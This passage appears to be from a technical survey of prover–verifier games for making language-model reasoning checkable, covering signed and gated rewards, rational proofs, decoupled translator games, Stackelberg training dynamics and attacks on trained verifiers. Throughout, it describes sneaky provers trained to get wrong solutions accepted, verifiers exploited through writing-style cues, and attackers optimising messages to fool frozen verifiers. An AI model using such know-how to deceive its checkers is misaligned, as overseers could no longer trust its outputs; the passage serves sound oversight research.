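Theory therefore favours the gated reward, but the signed reward worked best in training. Training alternated between the verifier and the prover over several rounds. With the signed reward, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps in later rounds to make its incorrect solutions as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. With the gated reward, the number of steps fell from round 1 to round 3 and began to rise only from round 5. The researchers considered these results too poor to justify testing the gated prover's solutions on people.

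Rewarding the prover only with the verifier's score gave mixed results. In each round the prover eventually learned to score highly with wrong answers, and the researchers ended the round when its accuracy dropped below 20 per cent. This generally took longer in later rounds, so the verifier became harder to exploit. But people's accuracy in judging the solutions did not improve significantly across rounds. That comparison comes from a pilot study with ten participants, and the researchers acknowledge flaws in its design.

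### Why the gated reward may have failed

Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky roles developed different writing styles. In the verifier's training data, most correct solutions come from the helpful prover and most incorrect ones from the sneaky prover. If the styles are recognisable, the verifier can predict correctness by identifying which prover wrote the solution. Suppose 95 per cent of helpful solutions and 5 per cent of sneaky ones are correct. A verifier that only recognised style would be right 95 per cent of the time without checking any arithmetic, but it would fail as soon as the sneaky prover copied the helpful prover's style.

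To test for this, the researchers trained a very small model to tell which role had written a solution. They measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. With the signed reward, this score approached 1 by the end of the first round but stayed close to 0.5 throughout the last round. With the gated reward, the roles remained easy to tell apart throughout training.

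The invented batch suggests how the gated reward could cause this. Suppose a sneaky prover starts with A, a convincing correct solution, and moves through C, an obvious error, to B, a convincing error. With the gated reward, the step from A to C raises its reward by 1.6 and the step from C to B adds another 1.3. With the signed reward, the same steps add 0.2 and 1.6. The gated prover thus gets more than half of its gain just for being wrong, whether or not the error is convincing, while the signed prover gets almost nothing until its error is convincing. This is consistent with the researchers' finding that, with the gated reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly and its solutions became convincing more slowly.

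The separation doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes an equilibrium, where no player can improve. In equilibrium, a sneaky prover would already have copied any style the verifier trusted, because doing so would raise its reward. The gated runs may not have come close to equilibrium.

The comparison also favours the signed reward. The researchers mainly tuned the share of solutions from each earlier round in the verifier's training data. They tuned this share for the signed reward with one size of verifier and used the same value for the gated reward. They tuned it separately for the reward based on verifier score alone. They acknowledge that better settings or more rounds might have helped the gated reward. The experiment therefore shows that meeting the theorem's conditions is not enough for good training, but not that the gated reward is inherently worse.

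### Paying for the truth

All these designs train the verifier on problems with known answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also identifies this reliance on ground-truth labels as a feature of prover–verifier games. Rational proofs, a branch of complexity theory, don't need these labels. The verifier accepts whatever answer the prover gives and pays the prover by a rule that makes the true answer earn the most on average.

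Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, show how to do this for counting. Take a formula in n true-or-false variables. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, tells Arthur how many of the 2ⁿ assignments make it true. Arthur cannot check the count, but he can try one random assignment. Let p be the share of satisfying assignments according to Merlin. Arthur pays

- 2p − p² − (1 − p)² + 1 if the random assignment satisfies the formula,
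- 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² + 1 if it does not.

Suppose a formula has three variables and 6 of its 8 assignments satisfy it.

| Merlin's count | Payment if the assignment satisfies | Payment if it does not | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 6 | 1.875 | 0.875 | 1.625 |
| 7 | 1.969 | 0.469 | 1.594 |
| 8 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 1.500 |

If the true share is t, reporting p lowers the average payment by 2(p − t)² compared with reporting t, so the average payment is highest only when p = t. A payment rule with this property is called a strictly proper scoring rule, and this one is a version of a rule that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper, which is why a verifier with log loss reports its actual probability estimate.

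Rational proofs can handle all counting problems of this kind with one message, but classical proofs cannot unless some widely held beliefs about complexity are wrong. The advantage disappears when the players can exchange many messages, because both kinds of proof then cover exactly PSPACE.

But the incentive can be extremely weak. If the formula has 100 variables and Merlin's count is off by one, he loses about 10⁻⁶⁰ of a unit of payment. *Rational Proofs against Rational Verifiers* (Inasawa and Yasunaga, 2017) uses a stricter definition, in which a prover with a noticeable chance of causing a wrong answer must lose a noticeable amount, meaning at least one divided by a polynomial in the length of the input.

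They also point out that the verifier may cheat, since it pays the prover. In a protocol for checking circuits, the verifier is supposed to choose at random which part of the computation to ask about next. In their example, asking about one part costs the verifier 15/8 on average and asking about another costs 7/8, so a verifier that wants to save money will pick the cheaper one. They propose that the prover and verifier generate the random choice together, so that neither controls it.

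With two provers, the verifier can pay one to check the other. *Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2017) illustrates this with a graph colouring problem. The verifier asks the first prover whether the graph's points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. A "no" earns 1 dollar and ends the exchange. If the answer is "yes", the first prover must also send a colouring, and the verifier asks the second prover whether it is valid. If the second prover objects, it must name a line whose ends have the same colour, and the verifier checks only that line.

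| Colouring sent | Second prover's reply | First prover gets | Second prover gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Agrees | $2 | $1 |
| Valid | Objects | $2 | $0 |
| Invalid | Agrees | $2 | $1 |
| Invalid | Names a bad line | $0 | $2 |

The second prover earns most by agreeing with a valid colouring and exposing an invalid one. Knowing this, the first prover sends a valid colouring if one exists, which earns it 2 dollars instead of the 1 dollar it would get for saying there is none. If none exists, it says so and earns 1 dollar, because an invalid colouring would be exposed and earn nothing. Unlike Morgana or the sneaky prover, neither prover is assigned a side to argue, and either would earn at least a dollar less by lying.

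The payments work only if each prover cares about its own earnings. If the two pooled their money, they would do best to send an invalid colouring and vouch for it, because that earns them 3 dollars together, while exposing the bad line earns them only 2.

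## Separating the solver from the explainer

A helpful prover has to find the right answer and write a solution that a much weaker model can check. In the experiments of Kirchner and colleagues, a prover trained to do both became more accurate during training but stayed less accurate than a model trained only to get answers right. The researchers call this gap a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* puts it at about 20 percentage points on grade-school mathematics, with 60 per cent accuracy instead of 80.

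The model trained only for correctness had the opposite problem. It began solving each question in several ways, so its solutions grew longer, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern across 12 reasoning models. They measured how well weaker models could finish tasks when given these models' incomplete reasoning traces, and traces from the highest-performing models were among the least useful.

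The theorem about helpful and sneaky provers doesn't predict this drawback, because it assumes a prover can write any solution to any problem. A real prover has to work out its answer in the same text that the verifier scores, so training it to score well also changes how it solves problems. The same model also played both the helpful and sneaky roles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this is why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each training round.

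They suggested training one model for accuracy and a second to turn its working into a readable proof. They expected accuracy to fall less this way. For safety, they also wanted to avoid training a model's working to look good, since that might encourage the model to hide its intentions.

### A fixed solver and two translators

*Mitigating Legibility Tax*, published in February 2026, turns this suggestion into a game. The researchers first train a solver for correct answers alone and then freeze it. A translator reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution for the verifier. The translator is one model with two roles:

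- The faithful translator argues for the solver's answer.
- The sneaky translator argues for an incorrect answer. It also receives the correct answer, so that it doesn't have to solve the problem in order to avoid it.

The verifier sees the problem and the translation, and it commits to its scoring rule before the translators choose their strategies.

A translator is *faithful* if its final answer matches the solver's on every problem. In one of the paper's problems, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. The correct answer is 42 + 126 = 168, but if the solver leaves out the addition and gives 126, a faithful translation must also give 126. The definition covers only the final answer, so a translator that discarded the solver's reasoning and invented a new argument for the same number would still be faithful.

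The new game also needs a new definition of completeness, though the definition of soundness is unchanged. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover's solutions to be both correct and accepted. A translator can't guarantee this if its solver makes mistakes, so the redesign requires only that the verifier give a score of 1 to every faithful translation whose answer is correct.

Let v be the verifier's score, let c be 1 if a translation's final answer is correct and 0 if not, and let f be 1 if it matches the solver's answer and 0 if not. With the same kinds of loss l and reward r as in the helpful and sneaky game, the players' aims are:

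- verifier's loss = ½ (average of l(v, c) over faithful translations) + ½ (average of l(v, c) over sneaky translations)
- translator's reward = ½ (average of r(v, f) over faithful translations) + ½ (average of r(v, 1 − c) over sneaky translations)

The only change is that f replaces c in the first half of the reward. The translator no longer earns anything for being right, but the verifier's loss still depends on the truth.

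### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that a verifier and a faithful-role translator are complete, sound and faithful if and only if they form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium with some sneaky translator. As before, the proof assumes that translators can write any solution and that every problem has a positive probability of coming up.

When the solver is right, the proof that such a protocol is an equilibrium follows the one for helpful and sneaky provers. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translation is incorrect and scores 0, so its reward is r(0, 1). Any other argument for the same answer would also score 0, and a different answer would get a lower reward because it would be unfaithful. The verifier still judges every translation correctly, so it has no better commitment.

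For the converse, completeness and soundness follow as before from the verifier's zero loss and the sneaky translator's search for convincing errors. Only faithfulness needs a new step. Any faithful translation earns more than any unfaithful one, so if a translator in the faithful role ever changed the solver's answer, it could earn more by restoring that answer.

A verifier weaker than the perfect classifier in the paper's proof can also reach zero loss. It must reject every incorrect solution and recognise at least one correct solution to each problem the solver gets right. On problems the solver gets wrong, it can reject everything without any loss. This argument is not from the paper. It implies that the redesign requires less of the verifier than the helpful and sneaky game, where the verifier must recognise a correct solution to every problem.

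### When the solver is wrong

When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, and it gets a higher reward the more convincing it makes that answer. The paper acknowledges that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier.

Suppose the reward is q(1 + v), where q is f for the faithful role and 1 − c for the sneaky role. If the solver says the library lent 126 books, the faithful translator earns 1 for defending 126 against a sound verifier. If it instead notices the missing addition and writes a perfect proof of 168, it earns 0. The faithful translator therefore has no reason to correct the solver, even when it could.

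The verifier has to catch the solver's errors itself. Telling the faithful translator from the sneaky one is not enough, because the faithful translator also argues for the solver's wrong answers. If the solver is right on 57 problems out of 100, the equilibrium verifier accepts the faithful translations of those 57 answers and rejects those of the 43 wrong answers, along with all 100 sneaky translations.

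This removes much of the benefit of recognising a solution's author by style instead of checking the work. If 57 per cent of faithful translations are correct and every sneaky one is wrong, judging by style is right 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent in the earlier example.

The guarantee covers the verdict and the match between two final answers. It does not make the solver more accurate, and after a rejection the user learns that the answer is wrong but does not get a better one. If the solver is always wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is complete and sound, because there are no correct translations to accept. As in the 2024 game, an accepted solution may contain faulty steps. In this game, it may also fail to describe how the solver reached the answer.

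In training, the researchers used a reward that treats the awkward case differently. They adapted the signed reward from the 2024 experiments. For each role, they sampled four translations of the same solution and normalised the verifier's scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A translation with a score of 0 or below earned −2, and so did one that didn't fit its role. Other translations earned their normalised score, except that the sign was reversed for faithful translations of wrong answers. Here are the rewards for an invented group of four faithful translations:

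| Normalised verifier score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the translator earns the most from a translation only slightly more convincing than average. This breaks the theorem's condition that a more convincing translation always earns more. The soundness proof can still hold, because it relies only on the sneaky translator to search for convincing errors. But the flat penalty of −2 also applies to sneaky translations, and it breaks the theorem's conditions for them too, because an unconvincing wrong answer earns no more than a correct one. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the game that the researchers used in training.

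### Accuracy and stability in training

The researchers used Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model, for the solver and the translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. They took 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged set of grade-school math problems, and trained the solver and translator on one half and the verifier on the other, with 16 sampled solver solutions to each problem.

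Training ran for eight rounds. In each round, a new translator trained against the current verifier, and then a new verifier trained on translations from every round so far. Each round counted twice as much as the one before, so the latest round supplied just over half of the verifier's data. The researchers ended the translator's turn early if sneaky translations became more convincing on average than faithful translations of correct answers.

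The published training curves cover the first two rounds. Faithfulness rose towards 100 per cent, and the sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1 to find convincing errors. In the researchers' version of the ordinary game, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall partway through training. Accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
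| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

Adding the translator lost about one correct answer in 1,024, so the system kept the solver's accuracy. But this was an easy test of the translator, because its prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator's final answer matched the solver's 99.8 per cent of the time. A model that only copied the answer would have done just as well, regardless of what else it wrote.

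The gap of almost 35 points between this method and the ordinary game is also hard to attribute to one cause, because the solver could reason at length before the translator wrote anything, while the ordinary prover had to write its proof directly. The researchers say this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the lost accuracy. Testing an ordinary prover with a private scratchpad would show how much of the gap comes from combining the two aims. The baseline also differed from the 2024 method in its models, its training algorithm and its verifier's loss. It stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover failed to become as convincing as the helpful one.

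It is much less certain that the translations became easier to check. The paper reports neither the trained verifier's error rates nor any tests with people. The researchers observe that faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, but a shorter solution is not always more legible, as one of their own examples, a problem about a library, shows. Before training, the faithful translator wrote five steps, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8 it wrote only two, stating that the library lent 42 books yesterday and 126 today, and then gave the answer 168. The sneaky translator wrote the same two steps and answered 126. The faithful translation had lost the addition, which was the one step a reader would need to tell the right answer from the wrong one.

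### A searcher that tests the verifier's caution

*Divide and Cooperate* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) separates two other jobs, finding evidence and answering from it. A searcher collects documents about a question, and a generator either answers from them or abstains. The searcher is rewarded if the evidence is sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain. The generator is rewarded for a correct answer, or for abstaining when the evidence is insufficient. The generator therefore also acts as a verifier of the evidence. The searcher isn't penalised when it finds good evidence and the generator misreads it.

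The generator may learn to abstain too often. To analyse this risk, Park and colleagues describe an idealised game with three players. Sufficient evidence has a difficulty h between 0 and 1. The generator first commits to a threshold θ in the same range, and answers from sufficient evidence only if h is no greater than θ. A helpful searcher wins if the generator answers from its evidence. A sneaky searcher wins if it presents sufficient evidence and the generator abstains. The sneaky provers in earlier games instead try to get bad solutions accepted.

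The generator's payoff depends on three weights: α for insufficient evidence, β for the helpful searcher's evidence and γ for the sneaky searcher's. Let C(h) be the probability that it answers correctly from evidence of difficulty h. This probability is 1 at h = 0 and never rises as h increases. The payoff is

α(1 − θ) + βC(h) if it answers the helpful searcher + γC(h) if it answers the sneaky searcher,

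where each h is the difficulty that the searcher in question chose.

The helpful searcher can always win with the easiest evidence, h = 0. The sneaky searcher wins with the hardest, h = 1, unless θ is 1, in which case it cannot win at all. Ties go to the easiest evidence for the helpful searcher and the hardest for the sneaky one, so their choices are always 0 and 1. The generator's payoff is then β + α(1 − θ) for any threshold below 1, and β + γC(1) at a threshold of exactly 1. Below 1, raising the threshold only loses reward, so the equilibrium is always at one end:

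- θ = 0 if α > γC(1)
- θ = 1 if α < γC(1)
- either 0 or 1 if the two sides are equal

Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.3 and C(1) = 0.5.

| Weight on the sneaky searcher (γ) | Payoff at θ = 0 | Payoff at θ = 0.5 | Payoff at θ = 1 | Equilibrium threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

Without a sneaky searcher, the generator uses a threshold of 0 and answers only from the easiest sufficient evidence. Once γ passes 0.4, it loses so much by abstaining on hard evidence that it answers from evidence of any difficulty. A threshold of 0.5 doesn't help, because the sneaky searcher's evidence is still above it. The threshold also depends on the generator's ability. If C(1) were 0.3, the threshold would be 0 again even at γ = 0.6, because 0.6 × 0.3 is less than 0.2.

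The generator is not a good verifier at any threshold θ, where 1 − θ is the share of insufficient evidence on which it abstains. At θ = 1, it never abstains, however poor the evidence. At any lower θ, it always abstains on the hardest sufficient evidence. The worst-case errors therefore add up to at least 1 at every threshold, so this game has no valid protocol by Hammond and Adam-Day's definition. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The game shows which way hard examples push the generator, but its equilibria do not guarantee reliable checking.

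In their experiments, Park and colleagues made sufficient evidence harder to use by adding three irrelevant or weakly related passages, instead of training a sneaky searcher. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a generator trained without these harder examples abstained much more often during training when it should have answered. Leaving them out had little effect on final accuracy. With abstention turned off, average exact-match accuracy across seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 39.8 to 39.2 per cent.

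## Whether training reaches the intended equilibrium

A good equilibrium is useful only if training finds it. Each network repeatedly adjusts its weights to lower its own loss, and two networks doing this need not settle at a verifier-leading equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee of finding one efficiently with neural networks, and they aim for an approximate local equilibrium instead.

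### Two directions on the erasure channel

The three-message game is small enough to follow training by hand once the prover can randomise. On input 1, the prover sends message 1, the proof, with probability a, and otherwise sends message 2, the erased bit. On input 0, it sends message 0 with probability b, and otherwise sends message 2. It can never send message 1 on input 0 or message 0 on input 1. In the protocol the designers want, a equals 1 and the verifier accepts only message 1.

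Anil and colleagues use this game to study gradient descent, in which a player lowers its loss by moving each number in its strategy against the slope. They smooth the verifier's loss with strength λ, so the verifier is never completely certain. Its best response to a given a and b is then to accept the messages with these probabilities:

- message 1: q₁ = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ)
- message 0: q₀ = λ/(1 + 2λ)
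- erased bit: q₂ = (1 − a + λ(2 − a − b)) / ((2 − a − b)(1 + 2λ))

With λ = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, the verifier accepts message 1 with probability 0.917, message 0 with probability 0.083 and the erased bit with probability 0.5. The prover wants acceptance on both inputs, so its loss, added over the two, is

−a ln q₁ − b ln q₀ − (2 − a − b) ln q₂.

In the simultaneous game, the prover treats the three acceptance probabilities as fixed. The slope of its loss is then ln(q₂/q₁) = −0.61 with respect to a and ln(q₂/q₀) = +1.79 with respect to b, so it raises a and lowers b. On yes-instances it replaces erased bits with proofs, which the verifier accepts more often. On no-instances it replaces a message that reveals the answer with an erased bit.

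With both changes, a larger share of the erased bits comes from no-instances, so the erased bit is less credible. The verifier responds by accepting it less often, which makes proving even more attractive. By the time a is close to 1, the slope in a is −2.40, about four times as steep as at the start.

A prover that leads also takes the verifier's reaction into account. Raising a would make the erased bit less credible, and the prover still sends that bit half of the time. This raises the slope in a by 0.83, from negative to +0.23. Raising b would make the erased bit more credible, which lowers the slope in b by 0.83, to +0.96. Because both slopes are positive, the prover lowers both probabilities and ends up sending no information.

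The table follows both provers in steps of 0.1 times the slope, with the verifier moving to its best response after each step. (The paper gives the formulas but not these paths.)

| Steps | Simultaneous: a | b | Erased bit accepted | Prover leads: a | b | Erased bit accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
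| 3 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 17 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

When the prover and verifier move simultaneously, the prover reaches the good protocol in five steps. The verifier is then no more likely to accept after an erased bit than after message 0, so the prover no longer gains anything by choosing one over the other on no-instances. When the prover moves first, it ends up sending only erased bits.

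A little foresight would do no harm at the starting point, because a prover that anticipated less than about 73 per cent of the verifier's reaction would still raise *a*.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Anil and colleagues prove a theorem for each direction. Both assume that the prover initially sends every permitted message with positive probability.

- *Simultaneous game:* with reasonable learning rates, the prover converges to always sending message 1 on input 1. The verifier accepts message 1 with probability 1 − ε and every other message with probability ε, where ε is a small number set by the smoothing. In the example it is 0.083.
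- *Prover-leading game:* with any learning rates, the prover converges to sending only erased bits, whatever the input.

"Reasonable" is a strong condition. The proof of the first theorem assumes that the verifier learns so much faster than the prover that it reaches its best response before the prover moves. It also uses exact average slopes, while real training estimates them from samples. Finally, it adjusts a and b directly, while a network can change them only through weights that affect its behaviour on both inputs.

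The channel also makes checking much easier. No prover can forge message 1, so the verifier only has to learn which message is the proof. In FindThePlus, by contrast, the prover can send any 32 numbers for any image, and the verifier has to learn to test them against the cells.

Neither theorem covers the verifier-leading game. For the two orders in which the verifier commits before both the prover and the instance, Anil and colleagues claim only local convergence on the channel, meaning that training converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium.

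### Which player should learn faster

Gradient methods for Stackelberg games normally make the leader learn slowly and the follower quickly, so that the follower stays close to its best response as the leader changes. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) require this difference in speed in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*. When the verifier leads, the prover should therefore learn faster, but the first convergence theorem has a fast verifier and a slow prover.

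The prover would be the leader in that theorem if speed alone decided who leads. The prover still reaches the good protocol because it ignores the verifier's reaction when it calculates its gradient. Fiez and colleagues make the general point that two players who follow their own gradients at different speeds are playing a Stackelberg game only if the leader also accounts for the follower's response.

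A fast prover also has a practical drawback early in training. Suppose an untrained verifier accepts messages 0 and 1 with probability 0.4 and the erased bit with probability 0.5. A fast prover soon sends only erased bits. Half of them come from each input, so the verifier's estimate of 0.5 is already right, and it never receives messages 0 and 1, which it misjudges. Training stops at the bad Nash equilibrium. A slower prover would still send some proofs while the verifier learned what they meant.

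Even a verifier that anticipated the prover's response would be stuck there if it considered only small changes. Accepting message 1 with probability 0.41 instead of 0.4 would not bring back a single proof, because the prover would still prefer the erased bit. The verifier would have to go above 0.5 before it saw any benefit. (This example is not from the literature.)

In their channel experiment, Anil and colleagues updated the verifier five times for every prover update. They tried ratios from 1 to 50 and found that 5 made training more stable. Extra verifier updates especially helped keep the verifier from ignoring the prover's messages early on.

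In FindThePlus, the prover and verifier each started with one update per step. Whenever the verifier's accuracy stayed above 75 per cent for 20 consecutive steps, the prover got more updates per step, up to a limit of 15. The extra updates shortened the last stage of training, in which a nearly robust protocol becomes fully robust, and made that stage closer to the verifier-leading arrangement than the channel experiment was.

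The researchers also trained the FindThePlus prover to classify the images by itself for 100 steps before the game began. This brought it to about 80 per cent accuracy, so its first messages were likely to contain something related to the label. Training it to convergence beforehand made the results worse.

### The leader's gradient

The slope that a leader should follow has a direct part and an indirect part. The direct part is the effect of the leader's own weights on its loss. The indirect part is the effect that comes through the follower, whose best response shifts when the leader moves. Loftin, Çelikok and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled Learning of Differential Stackelberg Equilibria with Commitments*, set out the formula. For a verifier with weights x and loss f, and a prover with weights y and loss g, it is

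total slope = ∂f/∂x − (∂f/∂y) (∂²g/∂y²)⁻¹ (∂²g/∂x∂y).

The last two factors describe how far the prover's best response moves when x changes, and ∂f/∂y converts that movement into a change in the verifier's loss.

An invented game with one weight per player shows the difference this makes. Let x be the verifier's strictness and y the prover's effort at deception. The verifier minimizes its loss f = x²/2 + y, and the prover minimizes its loss g = y²/2 − (1 − x)y. The prover's best response is y = 1 − x, so a stricter verifier faces less deception. The direct slope of the verifier's loss is x. A verifier that follows only this slope relaxes until x = 0, where y = 1 and its loss is 1. Adding the indirect part makes the total slope x − 1. A verifier that follows the total slope tightens until x = 1, where the deception stops and its loss is 0.5.

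The curvature ∂²g/∂y² is a single number when there is one weight, but with n weights it is an n × n matrix called the Hessian. For a prover with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. An algorithm doesn't have to write out the whole matrix, but it still has to calculate the effect of the matrix's inverse, which Hammond and Adam-Day call intractable for large provers. Loftin and colleagues add that in reinforcement learning, where a program can only estimate slopes from sampled play, estimates of the Hessian are noisy and take a lot of computation.

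Hammond and Adam-Day suggest a cheaper update called LOLA, for "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness". It replaces the inverse curvature with the prover's learning rate, so the verifier anticipates one small step by the prover instead of its full response. If that learning rate is 0.1 in the invented game, the verifier's slope becomes x − 0.1. It settles at a strictness of 0.1 with a loss of 0.905, which captures less than a fifth of the benefit of leading. LOLA may also fail to converge, though combining it with an older method called LookAhead restores local convergence to stable points. (Anyone implementing the full gradient from Hammond and Adam-Day's paper should note that the printed verifier update applies the learning rate only to the direct part. It should apply to both parts.)

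In Hi-C, a method from Loftin and colleagues, the leader makes a small random change to its strategy and commits to it while the follower adapts. The leader then observes its own payoff and updates its strategy accordingly. This requires neither the Hessian nor any knowledge of the follower's payoffs.

In the invented game, suppose the verifier starts at x = 0.5 and tries changes of 0.1. At 0.6 its loss after the prover adapts is 0.58, and at 0.4 it is 0.68. Hi-C divides each loss by the change that produced it, giving slope estimates of 5.8 and −6.8. Each estimate is far off, but their average, −0.5, is exactly the leader's slope. Loftin and colleagues prove that Hi-C converges under the same conditions as the Hessian method, as long as the follower adapts fast enough. For a prover–verifier game, this could mean retraining the prover for every update of the verifier.

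Even the exact leader's gradient has limited guarantees. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Fiez and colleagues prove that the method's only stable resting points are Stackelberg equilibria. Prover–verifier games are not zero-sum, because both players are rewarded for a "yes" on yes-instances. In such games, the method is guaranteed only to approach a stable equilibrium if it starts near one.

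Having a leader makes even less difference when the players' payoffs are identical, because the local Nash and Stackelberg equilibria then coincide, as Loftin and colleagues show. Agreeing on what counts as a proof is a problem of this kind, so a verifier that follows the leader's gradient may remain stuck with a prover that sends no proof.

Neither Anil and colleagues nor Hammond and Adam-Day used these methods in their experiments. Anil and colleagues alternated ordinary gradient updates instead. Hammond and Adam-Day list the omission as a limitation, because these methods would have brought their experiments closer to the theory.

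### Training in alternating rounds

Kirchner and colleagues trained their language models in rounds:

1. A fresh verifier learns to judge solutions sampled from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. The researchers freeze the verifier.
3. A fresh prover, in both its helpful and sneaky roles, trains against the frozen verifier by reinforcement learning.
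4. The new prover's solutions join the data for the next verifier.

The verifier and prover train on separate halves of the problems. No weights carry over between rounds, so the verifier improves only through better training data. Each earlier round contributes an equal share of that data, which preserves old tricks, but the newest tricks make up a smaller share as rounds accumulate.

Each round follows the verifier-leading order, in which the verifier commits first and the prover responds over thousands of steps. The prover's training does not account for how its solutions will change the next verifier, so it gives the prover no incentive to hold back information for later rounds.

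But the verifier doesn't fully lead, because it learns to catch past provers without anticipating the next one. In the invented game, this procedure would never leave x = 0, because each new verifier would take the existing deception as given and choose a strictness of zero. The prover's response is also incomplete in many of the experiments, because the researchers stopped a round once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions had become as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. A true best response would require training the prover until it could gain no more.

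The verifier's lack of foresight would matter less if training could produce a perfect verifier, which has no loss left to reduce. When the verifier makes mistakes, alternating rounds of training may settle on a worse rule than the verifier would choose if it anticipated the prover's response.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, a more recent paper, uses much the same procedure, with fresh models in each round. Its translator game explicitly aims to approximate a verifier-leading equilibrium. The researchers trained the translator, which is the follower, through a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that leaves the original weights fixed, so training could change it only in a restricted way. The evidence that the verifier became stronger is that the sneaky translator progressed more slowly in round 2, as the paper reports no separate attack on the finished verifier.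 Park and colleagues' generator also leads, but only in their idealised analysis.

### Attacks on the 2021 verifiers

To test whether a verifier was checking messages or only reading its prover's "tell", Anil and colleagues froze the verifier after training and gave the prover's side more resources. In one attack, they trained the prover for another 500 steps on the channel task and used the same setup for FindThePlus. In the other, they started from the prover's message for each instance and used the L-BFGS optimiser to adjust the message directly, raising the verifier's score for "yes".

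For comparison they trained a second verifier with a fully collaborative prover, whose aim was always the correct label. The results were:

| Task and attack | Recall, game | Recall, collaborative | "Precision", game | "Precision", collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel, trained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Channel, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus, trained prover | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
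| FindThePlus, optimised messages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The last two columns of the paper's tables are labeled "precision" but must show specificity, the term used in the captions, which is the share of no-instances that the verifier rejects. Precision cannot be zero when recall is 1, since even a verifier that accepts every instance in a balanced set has a precision of 0.5. The collaborative verifiers, which scored zero, therefore accepted every no-instance under attack. On the channel, such a verifier must have learned to accept an erased bit, which a prover can send on either input.

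The difference between the two kinds of training is so large that it probably does not depend on the details. The near-perfect scores call for more caution because, on the channel, the researchers kept training until the frozen verifier's scores reached 1. This result shows that training can reach the good protocol, in line with the theorem, but not how reliably it does so.

For FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated during training. The researchers reported the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, from the best of four runs with different random starts. If each run had only a one-in-four chance of producing a robust verifier, the best of four would still look robust about 68 per cent of the time. The researchers also used the same attack to help choose the verifier and to test it, so a fresh attack would have given a fairer estimate.

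### Attacks on language-model verifiers

The sneaky prover progressed more slowly in later rounds of the 2024 training, possibly because it shared weights with the helpful prover. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifiers from five rounds and trained separate attackers with only the sneaky aim. One attacker used the signed reward from the main training, another used the gated reward, and a third used the verifier's score alone.

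The first two attacks counted as successful when 95 per cent of the attacker's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third succeeded when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20 per cent. In general, attackers needed more steps against verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit.

The researchers measured a verifier's size by its pretraining compute relative to the prover's. The table combines the attacks with the outcomes of training at the two extremes.

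| Verifier's relative size | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, with inaccurate provers and poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 | Attackers with the signed reward or the verifier's score alone kept finding exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attacker found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
| 1 | No gain in robustness over the rounds, with accurate provers but poor legibility |

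The smallest verifier could reward nonsense. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The prover trained against this verifier began with a long passage about "useful notations", calculated 3 × 5 as 190 and concluded that "he paid a total of 385 dollars".

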